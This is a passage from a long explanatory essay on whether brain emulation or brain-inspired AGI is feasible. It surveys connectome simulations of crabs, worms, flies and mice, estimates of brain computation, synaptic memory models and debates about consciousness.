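The wiring diagram alone isn't enough to predict which rhythm the ganglion will produce. If experimenters block the nerve that brings neuromodulators to the ganglion, the pyloric rhythm usually slows or stops. Different neuromodulators then produce different rhythms, and some neurons switch from the pyloric rhythm to a slower one that drives the grinding of food.

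Very different circuits can also produce the same rhythm. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated the core of the ganglion as three cells joined by seven synapses. They combined five or six versions of each cell with five or six strengths for each synapse, which gave 20,250,000 circuits. About 4 million of these fired in roughly the right pattern, and 452,516, or 2.2 percent, also matched the timing in real animals. A synapse that was strong in one successful circuit could be weak in another. Similarly, in a set of simulated circuits that all fired in the same order, 7 of the 15 adjustable quantities ranged over more than 94 percent of the values allowed, according to *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*

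Marder (2018) reports in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* that many of the important quantities also differ two- to sixfold between real crabs with healthy rhythms. The differences become visible only under extreme conditions, such as severe heat, when the rhythms break down in different ways.

This is somewhat reassuring for an engineer, because a copy of the circuit would not need exactly the right numbers. But it also means that a simulation can match a recording without working the way the real circuit does. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* describes one response, searching for the whole range of settings that fit the data instead of stopping at the first. Even then, a connectome may leave out the quantities that matter most. In a later version of the three-cell model, described in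 *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic*, the rhythm withstood changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own ion channels, which don't appear on a wiring map.

### The worm and its wireless signals

Biologists have mapped the wiring of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* several times, so the worm offers the best test of how much a wiring map can predict.

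Randi, Sharma and colleagues ran that test in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), activating neurons one at a time with light and watching how the others responded. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 percent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Many pairs with a direct connection on the map showed no sign of one in the experiment.

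A signal can also reach a neuron indirectly, so Randi and colleagues used the connectome to simulate the whole network. Neurons predicted to respond strongly did tend to respond more than the rest. But the simulation's predictions of the size of each response were less accurate than assuming the same average response for every pair of neurons. The researchers then used a computer to choose the best strength and sign (excitatory or inhibitory) for every connection on the map. The predictions improved but were still poor.

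One reason is that worm neurons also communicate through neuropeptides and other molecules that bypass synapses. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on mutants that can't release these molecules normally, and found fewer working connections. For example, a neuron called RID strongly affected three kinds of neuron that it barely connects to on the map, but these effects shrank or disappeared in the mutants. The researchers identified 53 pairs of neurons that probably communicate only through such molecules. Signals between these pairs were about as fast as the others, so they can't all be slow background adjustments.

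Other researchers have begun to map these signals. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, and in 2023 Isabel Beets and colleagues found 461 matching pairs of peptide and receptor. Lidia Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues combined such matches with gene expression data to work out which neurons could signal to which. They predicted that a neuron type called AVD would be a hub of this network, and AVD appeared often among Randi's 53 pairs, so the peptide map has some predictive power. However, it shows only which neurons could communicate, not when or how strongly they do. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that included neuropeptides.

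Randi's experiment also has limits, because the worms were held still and their genetic modifications made them sluggish, with an average speed of 0.02 millimetres per second compared with 0.15 for normal worms. Some of the disagreement may also come from wrong assumptions in the simulation rather than from the connectome. Still, the measured responses predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than the wiring did.

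Models of parts of the worm have done better. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* covers the neurons that command crawling, and the simulated network favours forward movement, as the real one does. The most complete model, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 of the neurons in detail and connects them to a body with 96 muscles, which zigzags towards an attractive chemical like a real worm. But its builders had detailed electrical recordings for only five representative neurons, and they adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the network's activity looked right. As the crab models show, many other strengths might have worked as well. BAAIWorm also does not learn, whereas real worms can learn to associate a smell with food.

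Research on the zebrafish larva, which has about 100,000 neurons, has had clearer success on a smaller question. Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in one larva's brainstem, including those that keep the eyes steady between movements. A very simple model based on the map correctly predicted how strongly different groups of these neurons respond to eye position, as recorded in 20 other fish.

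### What the fly's wiring predicted

In 2024 the FlyWire project published a connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to simulate nearly the whole brain. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the first neuron's likely neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits the second.

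The researchers had to adjust only one number, the effect of a single synapse. They set it so that activating the fly's sugar sensors made a motor neuron called MN9, which helps extend the proboscis, fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. Then they used the model to predict which neurons take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae, and what would happen if they silenced or activated particular ones. Of the 164 predictions they compared with experiments on real flies, 91 percent were correct. One new prediction was that a little-understood group of taste neurons suppresses feeding.

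This is strong evidence that a wiring map can show how a short chain of neurons leads from a sense to a muscle, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the fly's behaviour. Every simulated neuron is silent until the researchers stimulate it, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also leaves out hunger, learning and nearly everything that neuromodulators do.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues studied the fly's visual system, where the wiring repeats across hundreds of similar columns. They built a network of about 45,000 neurons of 64 types, with connections taken from partial wiring maps. The maps don't give the strength of a synapse or the speed of a neuron, so they set those values by training the network to detect movement in film clips. Although they didn't train it on recordings from flies, its simulated neurons came to behave like the real ones, including types T4 and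 T5, which respond to movement in particular directions. The network did much worse with the wrong wiring, or with excitation and inhibition mixed up.

Lappalainen and colleagues succeeded partly because they already knew what the circuit was for. In Marr's terms, they combined an incomplete description of the implementation with a good guess about the computation, then used training to fill in the missing details. Nobody has an equally precise guess for most of the human cortex.

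### A simulated fly in a simulated body

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows a simulated fly following taste cues towards food, stopping to clean dust from its antennae, and eating. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company joined Shiu's brain model and Lappalainen's visual model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes information about touch and taste to the brain model and uses the activity of a few neurons to direct the body.

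Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs, and the brain model only signalled when to go forwards, turn or groom. Eon's engineers used only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of a fly's brain, and chose by hand how much each one should affect the body. They describe the visual part as somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affected what the fly did. The demonstration therefore mainly reproduced the feeding and grooming responses that Shiu had already found, now attached to a moving body. Shiu, who is Eon's head of engineering and also helped to write the report on brain emulation, is quoted in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* as saying that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

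The neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. This "digital sphinx" learned to walk, even though worms have no legs. Lifelike walking therefore can't prove that a brain model is accurate if a trained component sits between the brain and the legs. Researchers have to check whether a wrong or random connectome would do equally well.

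Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the fly's connectome with other networks by training each to control a simulated fly. The connectome needed less training to learn to move. This suggests that its structure is useful for controlling a body, but results from a trained network don't show what the wiring would do before training.

Muñoz Arias (2026) tested that more directly in *The cyborg fly*, using one connectome from a female fly and one from a male. Each covers the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which Eon's model left out. Muñoz Arias labelled every engineered part of the system to make clear what the wiring did by itself.

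| Behaviour | Result from the wiring |
|---|---|
| Extending the proboscis to sugar | Both connectomes did this in all five runs. |
| Resisting a push on a leg joint | Both did this, the male more strongly. |
| Reacting to a disc that grows as if approaching | The male's escape neurons fired strongly enough to trigger a take-off signal. The female's never did. |
| Standing, and walking on six legs | Neither could. The simulated fly tipped over. |
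| Stable flight | Neither could, although both could influence power and direction. |

Muñoz Arias then scrambled the connections in several ways. The response to sugar survived when neurons swapped partners only within the same cell type. It almost vanished when they swapped partners more widely, or when they kept their partners but the numbers of synapses were shuffled. This reflex therefore depends on which types of neuron connect and how strongly, not on exactly which individual neurons do. If the same is true of other behaviours, a useful description of a brain could be far shorter than a list of its connections, as the size of the genome suggests.

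Some of the differences between the two flies came from gaps in the data. For example, most of the neurons behind the female's left eye have no identified type, which probably explains why she steered properly in only one direction. Muñoz Arias also rebuilt another group's simulated fly and found that it steered toward a smell by following a rule the programmers had written. The connectome, which had appeared to guide the fly, supplied only a single number, for how attractive the smell was.

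Nobody knows exactly what the walking fly is missing. A map of the whole fly nervous system, published in Nature in June 2026, shows many local circuits that jointly coordinate behaviour, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. That is a good reason to include the nerve cord, but Muñoz Arias did include it. The remaining problem may therefore lie in things the maps don't record, such as the properties of individual neurons, or in how the simulation connects neurons to muscles.

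### A cubic millimetre of mouse

The mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as the fly's. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, or about 0.2 percent of its brain. The map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before mapping the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of these neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare a neuron's activity with its connections.

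Zhuokun Ding and colleagues found that neurons that respond to similar features of an image are more likely to connect than their positions alone would predict. An engineer might use a wiring rule like this, but it doesn't explain how the circuit recognises anything.

The most accurate predictions came from a model that didn't use the wiring. Eric Wang and colleagues trained an artificial network on recordings of tens of thousands of neurons from several mice, along with the mice's eye movements and running speed. To apply it to a new mouse, they kept the network's core and retrained only the parts that handle input and output. The network could then predict how that mouse's neurons would respond to new videos, and its artificial neurons responded most strongly to the same positions and angles as the real ones.

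By the definitions of Zanichelli and colleagues, this is a simulation rather than an emulation because it matches only the neurons' outputs. It is useful because scientists can show it thousands of images in an afternoon. But nobody understands the visual cortex, and the artificial network that models it is also hard to understand.

### What Markram promised

The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to simulate brain tissue in great biological detail. In 2009 he told an audience in Oxford that it was possible to build a model of the human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union began funding the Human Brain Project, a much larger effort under his leadership.

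Blue Brain produced detailed simulations of rat cortex. The first major one, in 2015, had about 31,000 neurons, and a later one had 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The simulated tissue was spontaneously active in much the same way as living tissue. When the researchers imitated the signals from a moving whisker, the timing of its response was realistic to within milliseconds. It also reproduced the results of some experiments in which scientists had switched off particular neurons. The project ended in 2024 without simulating a whole rat or human brain.

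The model's main weakness was that nobody had a connectome of the tissue, so the researchers placed simulated neurons in a block, connected them where their branches came close together, and removed connections until the density was realistic. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the resulting brain is realistic only in a statistical sense. Zanichelli and colleagues add that the researchers checked the model against responses to whiskers, although it represents a part of the cortex that doesn't specialise in whiskers. The problem seen in the crab is also greater in a model with millions of neurons, because a great many wrong settings could produce activity that looks right.

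The Human Brain Project ran until 2023 and cost about €600 million. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and its management, and a reorganisation the following year ended Markram's leadership. Scientists use the project's detailed atlas of the human brain, its shared research software and its computers with brain-inspired chips, but it did not produce a simulated human brain.

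Other groups have simulated networks as large as a human brain, mainly to find out whether computers could run them. A Japanese team simulated a cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, and its cells fired at plausible rates during a simulated eye reflex. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons on a cluster of graphics processors. No connectome of a human brain exists, so the researchers had to fill in nearly all the connections from averages and coarse scans.

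### The gaps in recording, mapping and computing

Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed what an emulation would require and how far each part of the work had got by September 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | All of it, several times | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, but not fully checked | About 80 percent |
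| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain | Individual cells in part of the brain |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 0.2 percent of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than 0.0001 percent of the brain | About 100 with a single probe |

The recording figures overstate how much brain activity has been captured. Most come from calcium imaging, which takes one to 30 pictures a second and so misses many individual pulses. The animals usually have to keep their heads still, and sessions last minutes or hours. In a mouse, light scatters too much to show single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep. Nobody has recorded every pulse from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal.

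Mapping has improved faster, partly because researchers can take their time imaging dead tissue. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish, and AI now does most of the tracing. Imaging a whole mouse brain would still take 40 to 50 of the largest electron microscopes five years and require about an exabyte (a million terabytes) of storage. The map would contain little information about receptors, ion channels or neuropeptides. A newer method swells the tissue so that synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes, and it can also label proteins, but researchers have used it at this level of detail only on small pieces of mouse brain.

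Computing power is the smallest of the three problems. A single modern graphics processor can do roughly enough calculations per second to run a simple simulation of a mouse brain. But the simulation also needs one to two terabytes of memory, several times what such a processor has, so engineers would have to spread it over many processors and move data quickly between them. A bigger problem is that nobody knows what numbers to put in the simulation. One team trained artificial networks to predict the worm's brain activity, and they managed about 20 time steps ahead. The team estimated that reaching 180 would take recordings from about 8,400 worms instead of 284.

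Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that researchers will soon be able to map much larger brains than they can record. They therefore want to start with small animals, where researchers can do both, and learn to infer what a neuron does from its structure and molecules. They would then apply the method to mice and people. The plan is sensible, but it depends on finding rules that hold across species, and Randi's results suggest that even rules for a single species of worm will be hard to find.

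### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) asked whether complete data, with all these gaps closed, would be enough to explain a brain. To find out, they applied neuroscientists' methods to a machine that engineers already understand, the processor from an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip, mapped all 3,510 of its transistors and written a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of the games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours.

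| Method | Finding | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | There seem to be several types. | The chip has one physical type of transistor, used in different circuits. |
| Disabling transistors one at a time | Some are necessary for only one game. | They do simple jobs, such as adding, that have nothing to do with a particular game. |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel drawn | A few respond strongly to particular levels of brightness. | Those transistors don't directly control brightness. |
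| Averaging activity over each region | Regions have rhythms that resemble brain waves. | The rhythms are by-products of the computation. |
| Testing whether activity in one region helps predict activity in another | Some of the links are correct. | The method also missed real links. |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing. | These signals are real but explain little about how the chip carries out instructions. |

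The second method can produce correct but misleading findings. Disabling a transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. The remaining 385 transistors affected only one or two games, so a researcher might have concluded that one of them was specifically responsible for Donkey Kong. None of the methods revealed that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next, which is what an engineering student learns.

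Critics replied that the chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning researcher, told The Economist that the chip carries out instructions one at a time, whereas a brain does many things at once. He added that neuroscientists have made real progress on systems such as vision. The chip is also a general-purpose machine. The games are stored outside it and use the same circuits, so Jonas and Kording were unlikely to find a part for each game. As they accept, a large mammal's brain is far more specialised. But the chip was easier to study in almost every other way, because it is small, has no randomness and they could measure everything in it.

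Another objection is that good neuroscientists start with a hypothesis and design a task to test it, rather than applying methods so blindly. Jonas and Kording only recorded the chip as it started up each game. They agree that they would have learned more by disabling transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as addition, but reply that neuroscientists can rarely make a brain do only one thing. John Krakauer and colleagues argued in the same year that researchers should analyse a behaviour carefully before looking for the neurons behind it. The work on flies supports this argument, because Shiu and Lappalainen both began with a well-understood behaviour or task and used the wiring to answer specific questions about it.

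The experiment is therefore good evidence that an explanation won't emerge just from enough data and standard analysis, but it doesn't show that brains are impossible to understand or that a machine has to be understood before it can be copied. The enthusiasts' simulation ran Donkey Kong because they had a complete wiring map and knew exactly what a transistor does. Neuroscientists have complete wiring maps for a worm and a fly, but they don't yet know exactly what the neurons of any animal do.

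## Must a machine reproduce the biological detail to do what the brain does?

An engineer building AGI may not need to know everything a neuron does. The machine has to match what the brain achieves, and it might do so with code that looks nothing like biology. This is the main reply to the complexity objection. The reply works well for circuits whose function researchers can specify, and less well for learning, where some of the biological detail is useful.

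### A tangled mechanism with a simple job

Steven Byrnes gives the fullest version of the reply in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. His argument has four steps:

1. The brain probably does some useful things by mechanisms that nobody will untangle in practice.
2. If a circuit is useful, it must exploit some regularity in the world or help with some larger job, so the useful part of what it does can't be very complicated.
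3. People can therefore work out what the circuit does and why that helps.
4. They can then write ordinary code that does the same thing, and ignore the mechanism.

For the first step, Byrnes points to a circuit that Adrian Thompson described in 1996. Thompson used simulated evolution to configure a rewirable chip to tell a low tone from a high one. The winning circuit used only 37 logic gates and no clock, which an engineer would normally include to time the signal. Some of the gates had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. The same design also behaved differently on supposedly identical chips, so it must have relied on physical quirks of the chip it evolved on. But a programmer could do the same simple job by counting how often the signal rises in a hundredth of a second, which is 10 times for the low tone and 100 for the high one.

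Byrnes also pointed out that nobody knew whether some very short computer programs would ever stop. An online collaboration settled his smallest example in 2024, when it worked out the longest that a five-state Turing machine, a very simple kind of computer, can run before stopping. Better tools may therefore be enough to explain some mechanisms that look inscrutable, although a neuron is messier than anything in this problem.

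Researchers still can't fully explain how the ganglion that controls a crab's stomach produces its rhythm, but Byrnes says he could give an AGI a rhythm with one line of Python. That line wouldn't respond to neuromodulators as the crab's neurons do, but an AGI wouldn't need it to, because it has no stomach to control.

The second step is the easiest to doubt. Recognising a face is useful, yet nobody has found a short rule for it, and engineers had to train networks with millions of adjustable numbers to do it. Byrnes answers that the learning algorithm has to be simple, but what it learns need not be, because a machine can learn it too. The argument therefore depends on something close to cortical uniformity. If the cortex has many inherited specialised circuits, engineers might have to explain each one separately.

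Byrnes is most confident about the neocortex because he thinks it has one broad job, predicting what will happen and choosing actions that bring rewards. Anything useful that a cortical circuit does should help with that job, perhaps by speeding up a search or improving a prediction, and an engineer could recognise the benefit. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, whose instincts may have no simple rationale.

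He even expects the main principles of human intelligence to be far easier to understand than the whole nervous system of a 100-neuron worm. Human intelligence is a known set of abilities, such as holding a conversation and inventing technology, but a full account of the worm would have to cover every way its neurons help it survive, including responses that matter only once in five generations.

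Byrnes presents all this as an explanation of his intuitions. He admits he has only a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" that researchers already vaguely understand how the neocortex produces intelligence, and he knows many neuroscientists disagree.

### Artificial ears and the weather

In *Signal Mappers Decouple*, the economist Robin Hanson makes a related argument in defence of brain emulation. He describes the brain as a signal processor, a system that has to maintain a particular relationship between its inputs and outputs. Any physical signal processor can vary in far more ways than its signals do. For example, its temperature changes and its molecules move. To work reliably, it has to keep most of this variation from affecting the signals. Hanson concludes that engineers can replace a signal processor if they know which of its variables carry signals and how each part turns inputs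 into outputs.

The writer Timothy Lee compared simulating a brain to forecasting the weather. He argued that one computer can emulate another because the designers wrote down which details matter. Nobody wrote a specification for the brain, he said, so a modeller has to guess what to leave out, and small errors would grow until the simulation went wrong. Hanson replied that brains, unlike the weather, evolved to process signals.

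Hanson's best evidence is the cochlear implant. Some 200,000 people had one when he wrote, and more than a million have received one since. A healthy inner ear has thousands of sensory cells. An implant divides sound into around 20 frequency bands and uses a few electrodes to stimulate the hearing nerve according to each band's loudness. Many users can follow a conversation, though music often sounds poor.

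So a crude copy of the right signals can do much of an organ's work. But engineers already knew what the ear was for, and each user's brain spends months learning to interpret the new signals. If engineers replaced the whole brain, no brain would be left to adapt to their mistakes. Hanson also expected artificial eyes to support his argument soon, but the first retinal implants on the market gave a few hundred people only crude vision, partly because each electrode stimulated many kinds of nerve cell at once.

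Hanson also notes that people can still do most jobs after a knock on the head or while mildly drugged, which suggests that the brain tolerates some interference. But a small dose of anaesthetic stops thought, so some of the chemistry is part of the signalling.

Hanson and Byrnes both want to leave out biological detail, but their approaches require different knowledge. Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that engineers need to understand how each type of cell processes signals, but not why the result works at higher levels. Byrnes wants them to understand what a circuit achieves and ignore its cells. The worm experiments are a bigger problem for Hanson than for Byrnes, because they show how hard it is to find all the signals even among 302 neurons.

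### How much computing would the brain take?

Another version of the complexity objection is that computers could never be fast enough. Byrnes notes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that some people dismiss AGI for this reason. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers made the case in detail in 2015. He estimated how many arithmetic operations a computer would need each second to do what the brain does:

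$$8.6\times10^{10}\times200\times(10{,}000\times5)\times(5\times50\times5)\approx10^{21}$$

The first number is the number of neurons in the brain, 86 billion, and the second is how many times a second the computer updates each one. The first bracket covers 10,000 synapses per neuron over the five most recent time steps. The second bracket covers 50 dendrites per neuron with five branches each, also over five time steps.

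Dettmers called the result a lower bound because it left out gene regulation, protein signalling and glia. The fastest supercomputer of the time would have needed to be almost two million times faster on practical tasks to reach it. He thought supercomputers might get there by 2037, but more probably around 2078 or later.

Byrnes replied in 2021 that Dettmers had multiplied numbers he should have added. Each synapse sits on one branch, so the computer doesn't need a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch. It can process the 10,000 synapses first and then combine the results along the 250 branches, which takes about 10,250 operations instead of 2.5 million.

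Byrnes also objected that the computer doesn't have to reconsider every combination of past time steps, because it can store the neuron's current state and update it, which removes a factor of about 25. Most synapses are also inactive at any moment, which removes another factor of ten or so. Together, all his objections lower Dettmers's figure by a factor of about 50,000, to roughly $2\times10^{16}$, but Byrnes asked readers not to treat that as his own estimate, since he was only showing that the original calculation was wrong.

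Dettmers accepted that AI need not copy everything in the brain, but he challenged people who wanted simpler models by asking, "Where do we draw the line?" Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, proposed an answer after consulting more than 30 experts. A process inside a cell can affect the brain's abilities only if it affects the signals that the cell sends to others, so a model that gets those signals right can simplify or omit everything else in the cell.

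Carlsmith estimated that the brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses and assumed that a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second. He thought this would probably also cover learning and the computation that determines when neurons fire.

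He thought chemical signals and glia could be important but would add little to the computation needed, because most of them are slower or less precisely targeted than signals at synapses. For example, a program could reproduce the zebrafish's giving-up circuit with a counter that seldom needs updating.

Carlsmith also tried scaling up from the retina, whose function researchers can partly reproduce. This gave a much wider range of estimates, depending on how much the retina is assumed to do.

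| Method | Operations per second for a whole brain |
|---|---|
| Dettmers's calculation | At least $10^{21}$ |
| Carlsmith's count of signals between cells | $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ |
| Scaling up a retina that only detects edges and motion | $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ |
| Scaling up neural networks that predict the retina's output | $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ |

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ operations a second would be enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that a computer would need more than $10^{21}$. He acknowledged that the deep network Beniaguev and colleagues used to imitate a single neuron could support a figure near $10^{21}$, but Spieler and colleagues later built a much smaller model, which weakens that case.

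A single H100, a common AI chip, can do about $2\times10^{15}$ simple operations a second, which is above Carlsmith's central figure. Reaching Dettmers's $10^{21}$ would take around half a million of them. The largest data centre had the equivalent of 300,000 in June 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the record capacity has doubled every seven months. On that trend, the largest data centre passed Dettmers's figure around the end of 2025. However, these are peak speeds, and Dettmers used a stricter benchmark on which supercomputers reach only a small fraction of their peak. Still, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading machine will reach a peak of $2\times10^{22}$ operations a second in 2030.

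Dettmers's December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* still argues against AGI's arrival but gives no new estimate of how much the brain computes. He now argues that moving data limits chips more than arithmetic does, that graphics processors have almost stopped improving, and that AI companies can keep scaling up for only another year or two. He also thinks a true AGI would have to do physical work. None of these claims depends on how much a neuron computes. AI was still improving quickly a year later.

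Byrnes doesn't think a machine has to be nearly as efficient as a brain. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, and he estimates that a computer could use about 10,000 times as much power before its electricity cost as much as a minimum-wage worker.

Engineers with enough hardware would still need the right program. Carlsmith stresses that the software may be very hard to create, and his hardware figures don't depend on how hard the brain's algorithm is to discover, or whether it can be discovered at all.

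### Synapses with several speeds

The best counterargument to Byrnes is that some of the biological detail may be part of the learning algorithm. Each connection in a standard artificial network is a single number, while a real synapse contains many interacting molecules that change at different speeds. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) reviews theories in which this complexity protects memories.

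New memories overwrite old ones. Models from the 1980s, which put no limit on how strong synapses could become, seemed to show that the number of memories a network could hold grew in proportion to its size. When theorists imposed realistic limits, capacity fell sharply. Synapses that change easily record new memories well but soon lose them, while synapses that resist change keep old memories but record new ones only faintly.

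Benna and Fusi found a way to get most of both advantages (*Computational principles of biological memory*, a 2015 preprint of work they published in 2016). They compare a synapse to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker represents the synapse's strength, and the other levels represent hidden chemical variables. Strengthening the synapse means pouring liquid into the first beaker. The liquid gradually spreads along the row, and some flows back when the first level drops, so a trace of the original change remains after newer changes have disturbed the first beaker.

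If $u_k$ is the level in beaker $k$, measured from its resting level, then for the beakers in the middle of the row

$$C_k\frac{du_k}{dt}=g_{k-1,k}(u_{k-1}-u_k)-g_{k,k+1}(u_k-u_{k+1})$$

Here $C_k$ is the size of beaker $k$, and each $g$ is the width of a tube. The equation means that liquid flows from higher levels to lower ones, faster through wider tubes. In the best arrangement, each beaker is twice the size of the one before it and each tube is half as wide. Each beaker therefore responds about four times more slowly than the last, so a few beakers can cover a very long time. For example, five of these beakers can replace a row of 31 identical ones.

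A memory stored this way fades in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the number of memories stored since. With $N$ synapses, its strength compared with the background noise is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{t}}$$

The memory becomes undetectable when this falls to about 1, which happens when $t$ is close to $N$. The full model does slightly worse, so Benna and Fusi describe its capacity as almost proportional to $N$.

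| Type of synapse | How the number of memories grows | Strength of a new memory |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels, easily changed | $\log N$ | Strong |
| Two levels, resistant to change | $\sqrt{N}$ | Weak |
| Earlier model with several internal states | $\sqrt{N}$ | Strong |
| Row of beakers | Almost $N$ | Strong |

For a million synapses, $\sqrt{N}$ is a thousand and $N$ is a million. The table leaves out constants, so these aren't exact capacities, but the gap between them shows how much the hidden variables could matter in a large network.

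The calculation assumes that memories are random and unrelated, and that an ideal observer can read every relevant synapse. Real brains may retrieve much less. The model is a proposal about what synaptic chemistry might be for, and nobody has shown that real synapses work as it describes. But it still works under realistic conditions, such as when its hidden variables have only a limited number of levels, which matters because a synapse may contain only tens of molecules of a key protein.

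In 2018 Christos Kaplanis, Murray Shanahan and Claudia Clopath gave artificial agents synapses of this kind, and the agents forgot less when they switched between tasks. Engineers could sometimes prevent this forgetting by saving facts in a separate database, but that wouldn't protect skills stored in the network's connections.

This example supports both sides. If real synapses work this way, an engineer who copied only their current strengths would lose most of the brain's memory capacity and couldn't detect the mistake from a wiring map. But one short equation, repeated for a few variables, reproduces the benefit. Benna and Fusi also found a broad class of less orderly models that perform equally well, so an engineer wouldn't need to know which molecules the brain uses. The machine would, however, have to store several numbers per connection instead of one.

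### Telling useful detail from by-products

Benna and Fusi could tell that the extra variables were useful because they already knew what they wanted a synapse to do. Researchers often don't have that knowledge, which can make the problem circular, because finding the brain's algorithm requires knowing which details matter, and that may require already knowing the algorithm.

Removing a part can break a circuit even if the circuit's task doesn't require that part. Thompson's circuit needed gates that weren't wired to its output, but telling two tones apart doesn't require them. Byrnes suspects the same of glia, though he says he knows almost nothing about them. He thinks removing glia would disrupt many of the brain's computations, but that if glia had never existed, evolution would have produced circuits that did the same jobs without them. Other details may compensate for the limits of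 biology. Neurons are slow, for example, so the brain may need elaborate parallel circuits for something a fast processor could do one step at a time.

A detail can also look useless because the test is too short. Deleting the slowest variables from a simulation of Benna and Fusi's synapse model would change little in the first few minutes, and the damage would appear only after the network had stored many more memories.

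Engineers building AGI have an advantage over researchers trying to explain the brain, because they can judge a biological detail by its effect on the machine's performance. They can add the detail to a learning algorithm and drop it if the machine doesn't learn better, without having to prove that the brain uses it for the same purpose. But they first need an algorithm good enough for the detail to make a difference, and a detail that works only in combination with others might fail when they test it alone.

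This approach wouldn't work for copying a particular person, because every detail that affects their character would matter. Byrnes doubts that even a scan of every neuron and synapse would be enough. He therefore accepts much of the complexity objection to emulation but rejects it for AGI.

### Could the biology matter only for consciousness?

A machine that is intelligent without reproducing the biology might still not be conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a version of this view, called biological naturalism, in a 2025 paper in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. He thinks that consciousness probably depends on being alive and that computation alone is unlikely to produce it.

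Seth starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts the causes of its sensory signals. Some of those signals come from inside the body, and predicting them helps the brain control things like heart rate and blood chemistry. Seth thinks emotions and the basic feeling of being a living self come from this regulation. The regulation extends to individual cells, which must keep producing energy and replacing their own parts to stay alive. He also doubts that anyone can separate what a brain does from what it is made of as cleanly as they can separate a computer's software from its hardware.

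If biological naturalism is true, simulating a brain may not produce consciousness, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. But a simulated calculator does add, and planning a route or proving a theorem is like adding in this respect. A machine that produces a correct proof has proved the theorem, whatever the machine is made of. So biological naturalism could be true without being an obstacle to AGI.

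Functionalists, who think that mental states depend on what a system does and not on its material, reject the comparison with rain. In his best-known argument for a similar view, David Chalmers imagines a surgeon replacing a person's neurons one by one with artificial parts that send exactly the same signals. The person would behave normally throughout and keep insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that their experience could fade without their noticing. Seth doubts that such perfect replacements are possible, since a neuron's firing is closely tied to its metabolism. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could carry out the procedure, but it doesn't show what would happen to the person's experience if someone did.

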